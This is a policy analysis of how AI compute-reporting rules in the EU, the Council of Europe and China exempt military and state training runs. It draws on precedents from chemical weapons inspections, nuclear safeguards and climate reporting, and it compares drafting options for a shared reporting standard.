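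The Act can apply to a ministry, since its definition of a provider includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model. The exemption is in Article 2(3), which preserves the member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. It therefore covers a private contractor's targeting software but not a military hospital's software for diagnosing civilians. The Commission's first draft in 2021 excluded only military systems, and the member states' governments added defence and national security during the negotiations.

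The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, but the compute threshold applies to *models*, which the Act treats as components of systems. The distinction matters when one model serves both civilians and armed forces.

A company that sells the same large model to hospitals and to a defence ministry has to notify the Commission, because the model is on the civilian market. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that a system with both civilian and military purposes stays within the Act, although the ministry's own military use of it does not. The notice would tell the Commission that the model exists and roughly how big it is, but would not have to mention the ministry.

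If the ministry then trains the model further on classified data for military use, that work is outside the Act. It would often go unreported even under the civilian rules, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The text is less clear about a contractor that trains a very large model for only one army. On a literal reading, the contractor should notify, because it has put a model on the market and the exclusion covers only systems. A government would answer that Article 2(3) protects its powers over national security in any event, and that the army will use the model only inside an excluded system. The government's reading seems more likely to prevail, since the preamble explains at length why military work belongs under other law.

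An army that trains a model on its own machines has a simpler case, because it has sold nothing. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts it into service in the developer's own system, but the rules already exclude purely military systems.

The exclusion ends if the use changes. If a police force uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to the system, and the police must make sure it complies.

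Courts can review at least some national security claims. In *Privacy International* (2020), Britain argued that EU law did not apply when it made telecom companies hand bulk communications data to its intelligence agencies. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because the duty fell on the companies. In a related judgment the same day, it distinguished such duties from measures that a state carries out itself. That distinction resembles the one between a ministry that rents computing power from a cloud company and a ministry with its own cluster.

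The judgments may help less under the AI Act, which excludes military purposes even when a company does the work. Article 346 of the EU's founding treaties also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The court has required governments that rely on this article to show why they need it, but no one can challenge a government for withholding information about a model without first knowing that the model exists.

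### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention requires governments to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold, but it offers treaty language that several Western governments have already accepted.

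Article 3 treats security and defence differently. Under paragraph 2, a government "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The paragraph also records an understanding that the exempt activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

Paragraph 4 reads in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It offers no choice and sets no conditions. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, which excluded defence from the organisation's work. A negotiator who copied it into a compute treaty would be adopting a limit that was written for that organisation and that the treaty does not need.

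In practice, the same work may fall under either paragraph. An intelligence agency that trains a model to sort intercepted messages would rely on paragraph 2, and that paragraph's understanding on human rights would apply. An army signals unit doing the same work could claim paragraph 4. Both would still be bound by other human-rights treaties. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. But that court hears complaints about harm to people, and a training run may finish long before the model harms anyone.

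Most training would fall outside the convention even without these exemptions, because paragraph 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy.

### Military data and military networks in China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 regulates how organisations store and use data. Its Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to measures that the Central Military Commission makes "in accordance with this law". The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 has a similar clause for military networks, but without that phrase. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. It kept the military clause and added an article that supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger safety oversight.

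These clauses determine who writes the security rules for certain data and networks. Neither law requires anyone to report training runs, so the clauses do not exempt the PLA from any such duty. If China added one to either law, the PLA could cite the clauses to argue that the commission already regulates its data and networks.

Neither law defines "military data" or "military network", and both terms can be hard to apply. Commercial satellite images are civilian data when a company sells them, but they may become military once a PLA unit has labelled the ships in them. A commercial cloud could hold both versions. Under China's Legislation Law, the commission's regulations apply within the armed forces, so the cloud company would presumably follow state secrecy law and its contract with the PLA instead.

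Civilian government bodies have no comparable exemption. The Data Security Law has a chapter on government data, and under the Cybersecurity Law, if a government office neglects the security of its network, its superiors can order it to correct this. A city's computing centre would therefore have to comply with both laws unless it could show that the data or network in question was military.

### Services to the public

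China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Its examples include companies, universities and research institutes, but not ministries or the PLA. A planning tool for army officers would still be exempt, because it is not offered to the public.

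Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators can also make a provider explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. The measures do not ask for training compute, and the duties begin only when a service is offered to the public. A company could therefore finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP for its own use without telling the Cyberspace Administration, which leads enforcement. Internal chatbots fall outside the measures whether a bank or an army uses them.

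None of these rules would reveal a military training run to a civilian regulator. The closest provision is Article 21 of China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, which requires cloud providers to obtain each customer's real identity and to refuse service without it. The article makes no exception for military customers, so a PLA unit that rented chips openly would leave its name with a civilian company, and investigators might later see it.

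China already has a basic version of the customer check that American officials proposed in 2024. But providers do not have to report large customers or ask them what they are training. Like the American check, the Chinese one would not reveal a contractor's work for the PLA or cover the PLA's own chips. The surveys under the mobilisation law might record the chips, but not the models trained on them.

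### Announcement No. 48

A newer Chinese measure does use training compute. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted for export. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way when the announcement came out.

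The draft restricts exports of model weights trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, the same threshold as in the American proposals. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网) also reports, in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), that restrictions apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights).

Size and training compute can give very different answers. A common estimate of training compute is:

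$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters active for each token} \times \text{training tokens}$$

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A model with 2 trillion parameters, built in the same proportions and trained on the same amount of text, would need about $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the compute threshold. A reporting rule that borrowed from the draft should use the FLOP figure, because a parameter count does not show how much hardware a developer used or for how long.

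#### Does it bind state bodies?

The duty to register falls on "technology export operators" (技术出口经营者). The announcement's main text neither names nor exempts state or military bodies. The word for "operator" suggests someone who trades, which would naturally include a state-owned company, or a university or state research institute that licenses its technology abroad. A ministry that gave a model to a foreign government would be harder to classify, because it could argue that this was diplomacy rather than trade.

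The armed forces have a stronger argument under one of the laws behind the announcement, the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which place exports of "military technology" under separate rules. If the PLA supplied a targeting model to a friendly army, it could claim that those rules applied instead of the registration duty. A state institute exporting a translation model could not make that claim, even if the PLA also used the model.

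The larger gap for a reporting rule is that the duty to register depends on export. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Registration is required when someone transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or passes control of its owner to a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Training a model does not count as an export, so a state laboratory could train one with $10^{27}$ FLOP and give it to the PLA without registering it.

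Foreign use does not always trigger the duty either. The spokesperson said Chinese companies are not exporting a restricted model when they let foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model on a server abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

#### What the records could be used for

The main registration details are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. China's Ministry of Commerce does not include training compute among them. If a company registers weights under the compute criterion, officials can infer that the company believes a run of at least $10^{26}$ FLOP took place. They would not learn the exact total, when or where the run happened, or who paid for it.

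*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and another private AI company, MiniMax, had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This shows that Chinese officials can collect information about named models within days, but it is not evidence that they could collect it from a military laboratory, which would usually have no reason to export.

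The records would also omit models that are already public, because the draft excludes published technology. Future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, so if Chinese officials keep the applications, they will have a list of major open models as they appear. Automatic licences for companies building their own computing centres abroad could produce a similar list of Chinese-owned clusters overseas, although a licence for the technology need not include the number of chips or the names of the users.

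Under China's proposed export bans, the most military items would leave the fewest records. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, lists high-performance AI agents made wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work among the proposed bans. The list also includes models that offer services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives a similar account in English. At present, anyone exporting one of these agents would have to register first, but once the ban takes effect there will be no lawful exports to register.

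The text of the Chinese ban separates AI made for defence from other AI by its main use. A negotiator could start from that wording when defining a military model, since China's own ministries drafted it. But the wording suits a purpose-built agent better than a general model.

### How the exemptions compare

Only some of these provisions are strictly exemptions. The others limit what the duty covers, which has the same effect for a military user.

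| Provision | What triggers it | Who decides first | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | An exclusively military, defence or security purpose | The developer or user, often on a government's word | National and EU courts, if someone brings a case |
| Council of Europe convention, national security | Activities that protect national security | The government concerned | Courts, under human-rights or national law |
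| Council of Europe convention, national defence | Any matter relating to defence | The government concerned | Courts, but only under other law |
| Data Security Law | Military data | The Central Military Commission | In principle the national legislature |
| Cybersecurity Law | A military network | The Central Military Commission | In principle the national legislature |
| Generative AI measures | No service to the public in mainland China | The developer | The Cyberspace Administration, if it learns of a public service |
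| Announcement No. 48 | No transfer abroad, or export of military technology under separate rules | The exporter | The Ministry of Commerce, for transfers under its own rules |

The EU's exclusion depends on what a model is for, whatever type of organisation does the work, and the exemptions in the Chinese statutes depend on data and networks. The user's identity alone therefore doesn't settle whether any of them applies. Officials need not decide whether a university with one navy contract is a military body, but they must decide what a particular model is for or whose data went into it, which is harder for outsiders to check.

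The legislature appears in the Chinese rows because the constitution makes the commission's chairman responsible to it. Xi Jinping is that chairman and also leads the Communist Party, so the legislature is very unlikely to challenge him. The ordinary courts cannot hear suits over acts of state in defence. In Europe, a judge can at least ask for reasons, though usually years later.

All of these gaps can apply to a single model. For example, a state laboratory might train a model with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on hospital records and army supply data to plan deliveries for both hospitals and troops.

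If the laboratory is in the EU and at first supplies only the army, it has a good case for not notifying anyone. When it starts selling to hospitals two years later, the Commission learns of the training run long after it finished. If it had sold to hospitals first, the Commission would have heard about the model on time, but not about the version the army later adapted. Under the Council of Europe's convention, the government could describe the whole project as a defence matter, because paragraph 4 lacks the word "exclusively", which limits the EU's exclusion.

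In China, the PLA could classify the combined dataset as military data or move the training onto a military network. The generative AI measures would not apply as long as only hospital staff used the model, even if hundreds of hospitals adopted it. If a hospital in Malaysia used the model over the internet, Announcement No. 48 would still not require registration. The ministry would have a record only once the laboratory sent the weights abroad or licensed them there.

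### Why governments exempt themselves

European governments justify exempting defence and security users partly by the division of powers. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the European Commission has no general authority to supervise armies. In China, the ministries that regulate technology companies face a similar limit, because the Central Military Commission is a separate state organ that does not answer to them. In both systems, a civilian regulator would need new authority before it could demand reports from the military.

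Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, including systems involved in the use of lethal force. Critics reply that this law governs how armed forces fight and barely covers how they train models. The closest existing duty is in Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. A general-purpose model that an army uses for both translation and planning might never be reviewed.

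Governments also have a reason to keep the reports secret, because the date, size and location of a training run could help a rival estimate when an army will have a new capability, or choose which data centre to attack. This is a good argument against publishing the reports or sharing every detail, but a weaker one against telling a security-cleared official in their own country that a run took place. Intelligence agencies in many democracies already report secret operations to a court or a parliamentary committee.

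In a 2022 opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, the legal scholar Douwe Korff objected to excluding military and national security uses from both European instruments, which were then still under negotiation. In early 2024, civil society groups and academics asked the convention's negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. A common worry is that governments can stretch the term "national security". The European Parliament's spyware inquiry supported this concern in 2023, when it found that governments had invoked national security after surveillance of journalists and political opponents.

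These critics mostly want to protect people from their own governments. A judge or an independent inspector with security clearance could do that without informing any other country. If the German army reported secretly to a German judge and the PLA reported to the Central Military Commission, neither country would learn anything about the other. If governments could no longer exempt themselves from domestic rules, there would be records of state-run training, but a shared rule would still require governments to agree on what to show each other.

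## How earlier treaties dealt with military sites and state secrets

Governments have already had to decide what to disclose about their militaries' chemicals, uranium and fuel. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites but lets the host country protect unrelated secrets during an inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to open to inspectors, while other countries must declare all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under climate reporting rules, countries report a national emissions total, which may not show the military's share separately. China takes part in all of these systems.

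### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* took effect in April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Many toxic chemicals are also used to make plastics, medicines or pesticides, so the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use.

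The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt armies. A defence laboratory that makes a little nerve agent to test gas masks has to declare the work and admit inspectors. Within 30 days of joining, a country must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that make them and any site used mainly to develop them since 1946. Every year it must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts.

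A treaty can set a lower threshold for declarations than for inspections. For one large group of industrial chemicals, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, but inspectors visit only sites that declare more than 200 tonnes.

Routine inspections cover both military and industrial sites that have been declared, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Inspectors give one to five days' notice, depending on the chemical, and compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 they had made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

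#### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cannot find undeclared sites, so any member can demand a challenge inspection of any facility on another member's territory, including military bases, whether "declared or undeclared" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

The accusing government must name the site, the treaty provision it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Otherwise it goes ahead on a timetable set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

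| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours of landing | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another that contains it |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The host brings the team to the site, where inspectors take over the watch on the exits |
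| Up to 72 hours after reaching the site | The two sides can go on negotiating the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The host must let the team in |

A host state can take up to about five days after learning of an inspection to let the inspectors in. It must let them into declared sites sooner. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the inspection team.

#### Managed access

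Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

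In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected breach. Under the annex, the host may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. If inspectors ask to see a hangar that holds a secret aircraft, the host could cover the aircraft, let one inspector look in from the door and allow a test that shows only whether nerve agent is present.

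The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. Using this power would probably violate the convention, which does not allow reservations to its articles. Drafters who want managed access in a compute agreement should therefore check each country's implementing law as well as the treaty text.

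#### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The procedure does not explain this, because blocking an inspection takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes, and an accused state with only a few allies could not stop one.

Governments are reluctant to request inspections of suspect sites largely because of the political risk. FDD (2021), a study by a Washington think tank, points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot request access to a suspect site on its own authority. One government has to accuse another, and the evidence it submits may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state ends up in a stronger position.

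In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, Saudi inspectors searched the cargo with American experts present and found no such chemicals. China demanded an apology, but the United States refused.

Governments also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. The OPCW already had a fact-finding team for Syria, and that June its members voted, with China opposed, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks there. Some diplomats argue that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters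 cheating, but nobody can test this while the procedure remains unused.

A state can refuse an inspection even when the inspectorate itself has the right to request one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request special inspections, and in 1993 it asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and a few weeks later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

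#### What China accepted

When China ratified the convention in April 1997, it accepted challenge inspections of PLA bases on the same terms as other members. It also declared that members should not abuse these inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. China has since declared former weapons factories and received hundreds of routine inspections.

Two PLA institutes have also served as OPCW-designated laboratories, which analyse samples for the inspectorate. One belongs to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which the US government put on the Entity List in December 2021. A military organisation can therefore be trusted to work for international inspectors even while the US restricts its purchases of American technology.

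The US State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses. Even so, the United States has not requested a challenge inspection.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must let the IAEA check all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

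Under the IAEA's model agreement for these other members, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors verify them with their own measurements, supported by surveillance and seals. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so no copy leaves the country. The IAEA must also protect what it learns and may not share it with other governments, except for specific information it gives to its Board of Governors.

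#### Why nuclear-weapon states choose their sites

China openly has nuclear weapons, so inspectors cannot show that it has none. For the same reason, the five recognised nuclear powers offer some civilian sites for inspection voluntarily, partly to answer complaints that the burden falls only on other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, China was the only one of the five with no civilian plant under safeguards when it made its offer in 1985.

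The resulting agreement took effect in September 1989. Its Spanish edition, the IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989), shows how much control China kept. China draws up the list of sites and can add or remove them as it sees fit. The IAEA then selects which listed sites to inspect. China can still withdraw material from a selected site by notifying the IAEA, and safeguards on that material end with the notice. Inspectors can detect unannounced withdrawals but cannot object if China gives notice.

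If a compute agreement followed this model, each government would list some state computing centres, inspectors would visit a few of them, and the army could move its work elsewhere. Inspectors would become familiar with Chinese and American data centres and could test their methods there, but they would learn almost nothing about how much training the state runs in total.

#### The clause for submarine fuel

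The treaty bans nuclear weapons for most of its members but does not ban nuclear-powered submarines. Inspectors cannot easily visit a submarine on patrol, and navies treat reactor designs as secret. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that nobody will make a nuclear explosive from it in the meantime.
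2. The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports of it.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting arrangements. It does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified details about it. Reports under the clause therefore include how much material a navy has, but not what the navy does with it.

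No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Australia, which plans to buy and build nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the 2021 AUKUS partnership, would be a major test. In June 2026, *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) reported that talks on the arrangement were continuing and covered the accounting area for the material and the approach to new facilities. IAEA inspectors had also visited relevant locations and collected environmental samples.

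Australia and the IAEA had still not agreed by September 2026 (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). On 18 November the IAEA's board discussed naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea as separate agenda items (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026*, 2026).

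South Korea is earlier in the process. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that by September the country had formally asked to begin consultations on its own arrangement, and that it wants to launch a first submarine in the mid-2030s. In its first report on the project, in November, the IAEA said it was satisfied with the country's cooperation, according to the South Korean news site Pressian (2026). Talks will continue in 2027.

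China has repeatedly put Australia's programme on the board's agenda. It objects that two nuclear-weapon states would transfer large amounts of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. According to Mayhew, writing for the European Leadership Network, the opponents' main request is for a special board committee to negotiate a model arrangement. Britain, speaking for the three partners, replied that the IAEA may negotiate directly and confidentially with the country concerned, and that any agreed arrangement will still go to the board.

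This dispute will probably come up again in negotiations over compute reporting rules. China has argued that when another country takes a military exception, governments in general should help set its terms. That position would make it harder for Chinese officials to reject similar scrutiny of the PLA's exception, though they could answer that China's own safeguards agreement has always been voluntary.

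#### The American national-security exclusion

After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement that strengthens safeguards agreements. It gives the IAEA information about more kinds of nuclear work and access to more places. The American version took effect in January 2009.

Under Article 1.b, the United States applies the protocol except where this would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The United States decides for itself what qualifies, and another provision lets it use managed access in connection with such activities.

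The American protocol imposes a weaker duty than the chemical convention. If a chemical inspection reaches a secret room, the host has to find some way to satisfy the inspectors about what is inside. Under the American protocol, the government can exclude the whole room without giving the IAEA any other evidence. The United States accepted a weaker duty because it already has nuclear weapons and inspectors have no ban to enforce there.

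China signed its own protocol in December 1998, and it entered into force in March 2002, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The American protocol entered into force seven years later. China's protocol mainly covers nuclear trade and joint work with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it does not open China's military programme to inspection.

### Military emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted only some military emissions, although people often say it exempted all of them. A decision that governments adopted with the protocol kept emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" out of national totals and asked countries to report them separately. Emissions from other operations stayed in the totals, as did emissions from fuel that an army burned at home.

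A peacekeeping mission under a UN mandate clearly qualified for the exception, but governments could disagree about whether a coalition that claimed to act in collective self-defence also qualified. The United States had pressed for the exception but never ratified the protocol. China ratified in 2002, but as a developing country it had no emissions target and only had to submit occasional reports.

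The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Its reporting rules, which governments adopted in 2018, require every member to submit a national inventory of emissions, with some flexibility for developing countries. The total should include the military's domestic fuel use. But the rules allow countries to combine categories to protect "confidential business and military information", so readers may not be able to identify the military's share.

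The usual emissions accounting method has a category for fuel delivered to armed forces. The country that supplies the fuel counts it, even if a foreign air force burns it. Some governments enter partial figures, and others put military fuel under general transport or public buildings. China accepted the Paris Agreement's rules when it ratified the agreement in 2016. It submitted its first report under them at the end of 2024 but has not published a total for the PLA. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

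In 2022 two outside researchers, Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell, estimated that armed forces and their suppliers cause about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. Their range ran from 3.3% to 7% because, even after 25 years of international reporting, few armed forces published usable figures and they had to extrapolate from those.

Climate reporting shows that a reporting system can include an army without revealing much about it. A national compute total could work the same way, but it would hide less, because a few companies own most large clusters and some publish their size. Suppose a country reports 2 million AI chips and its companies are known to own 1.9 million. A rival could infer that the state owns most of the remaining 100,000.

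### How well the precedents fit compute

Chemical weapons inspectors can look for particular molecules, but a chip does much the same arithmetic whether it trains a weather model or a targeting model, so inspectors could not infer the purpose of a training run from the hardware. This is a serious problem for a compute rule that exempts military runs, because inspectors would have to determine what each run was for. A rule that covers every run above a threshold largely avoids the problem, since inspectors would need to know only the run's size.

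Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while nuclear accountants work with powders and liquids and always have to allow for some measurement error. But there are far more chips than there are items under seal today. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), while Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer alone has about 44,500 chips. Inspectors could seal whole racks instead of single chips, but technicians would then have to break the seals to make repairs.

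A chip count is also less informative than a weight of uranium. A kilogram of fuel in a submarine cannot be in a power station at the same time, so a declared quantity limits what a navy can do with it. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations for an army in 145 days and then return to civilian work. A rule that copied paragraph 14 and recorded only hardware on loan to the military would also need to record the length of the loan to put an upper limit on how much training the military could do.

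Past computing is also harder to detect than past nuclear or chemical work, which can leave particles or breakdown products on surfaces for inspectors to collect long afterwards. A finished training run leaves weights and logs, which staff can copy and erase. At 16 bits each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The chemical convention's exit checks apply to vehicles, but exempt people leaving the site and their private cars. In the five days before inspectors are let in, a host could easily remove the evidence of how 20,000 chips had been used, though it would struggle to move the chips themselves unnoticed.

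The protections in managed access also need rewriting for data centres, where the computers are what the inspector comes to see. Those protections let the host cover its computers and log them off. A chemical inspector can still do the job under those conditions, because the computers are incidental to it.

A reporting rule bans nothing, so an army would not break it by having a large model and has less reason to lie than an army with hidden nerve gas. But governments opened military sites to chemical inspectors in return for a ban on their rivals' weapons. Defence ministries will probably concede less for a reporting rule, because it gives them only information about their rivals' training.

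The precedents fit compute reporting worst on secrecy. Managed access protects secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and paragraph 14 protects a submarine's design because the weight and composition of its fuel reveal only part of that design. With compute, the reported number can itself be the secret, because rivals would see a sudden tenfold increase in the size of an army's training runs as a warning.

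The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects military information but bans nothing. Since the early 1990s, governments have voluntarily reported to it how many tanks, warships and other major weapons they import and export. China took part at first, stopped in the late 1990s because the United States had included its arms sales to Taiwan, and returned in 2007. A shared compute register that listed data centres in Taiwan as those of a separate country would run into the same objection from China.

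## Choosing what a shared standard requires of state-run training

None of the earlier treaties contains text that a drafter could copy for state-run training. The drafter has to decide who must report and which state bodies to exempt, and the two decisions depend on each other. For example, if only cloud providers have to report, a rule with no exemptions still does not cover an army's own data centre.

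### Four ways to write the duty

The options below are ordered from the widest exemption to none. In each, "large" means above a threshold that the drafter would set elsewhere in the text.

| Option | Model wording |
|---|---|
| 1. All state-owned bodies exempt | "Every provider shall report its large customers, but this duty does not extend to state-owned providers or customers." |
| 2. Government and military customers exempt | "Every provider, whoever owns it, shall report its large customers, except government bodies and armed forces." |
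| 3. Only the military exempt | "Every provider and every owner of a large cluster shall report its users and training runs, except the armed forces and security services." |
| 4. Nobody exempt | "Every provider and owner shall report its users and training runs, but the armed forces and security services shall report only yearly totals." |

Option 1 is the easiest to apply, because company registers usually show who owns a business. But it would exempt far more than armed forces. A state telecom operator's cloud business would report nothing, even if all its customers were private companies. The drafter would also have to set a minimum percentage of state ownership, because provincial funds hold minority stakes in many Chinese technology firms.

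Under Option 2, reporting depends on the type of customer. A state-owned steel company that rents chips would appear in the provider's report, but a ministry would not. Public universities and hospitals are harder to classify. China's leading universities are nearly all public, so if "government bodies" includes them, the exemption covers a large part of the country's AI research.

Under both of these options, a private or public organisation that trains on its own chips reports nothing. Option 3 puts a reporting duty on the chips' owners, so a state laboratory with its own machines has to report its large runs. A contractor that trains a model for the navy also has to report, because it is not itself an armed force. Defence ministries would probably ask to add "or anyone working for them" to the exemption for armed forces, and a single contract would then be enough to exempt a company's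 training run.

Under Option 4, drafters must decide which totals the armed forces report. A count of chips does not show how much training was done on them. A yearly total of operations is better, but a total of $10^{27}$ could mean ten runs of $10^{26}$ or a thousand runs of $10^{24}$. A drafter who mainly wants to know about very large runs should also ask how many runs passed the threshold.

### What each option would cover

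A hypothetical country has 1,000,000 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100. Private companies rent out 30% of them and keep 25% for their own work. State-owned centres with outside customers have 25%, state laboratories use 12% themselves, and the armed forces and security services have 8%. For simplicity, the example assumes that no state body rents from the private companies and that the state-owned centres have no government or military customers.

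| Chips | Number | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, rented out | 300,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private, own use | 250,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned centres with outside customers | 250,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State laboratories, own use | 120,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and security | 80,000 | No | No | No | Totals only |
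| Share covered | | 30% | 55% | 92% | 100% |

The largest gain in the table, 37 percentage points, comes from moving from option 2 to option 3. Private companies' own chips account for 25 of those points, so most of the gain has nothing to do with the state. Negotiators who argued only about exemptions could miss the more valuable change, requiring owners to report.

Options that cover the same share of chips can also give the regulator different information. If the drafter added a duty on owners to option 1, it would cover 55% of the country's chips, the same as option 2. The regulator would then learn about private companies' own training but nothing about who uses the state-owned centres. Under option 2, it would learn who uses those centres but nothing about the companies' own training.

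The results depend on the assumption about private providers. If civilian ministries rented a tenth of the private companies' rental chips, coverage would fall to 27% under option 1 and 52% under option 2. It would stay at 92% under option 3, which exempts only the armed forces and security services.

The same rule can also cover very different shares of two countries' chips. Suppose that in a second country private companies rent out 60% of the chips and keep 30%, state laboratories have 2%, and the military has 8%. Option 1 would cover 60% of that country's chips, twice the share it would cover in the first country, so the second country's negotiators would have good reason to refuse it. Option 3 would cover 92% in both countries.

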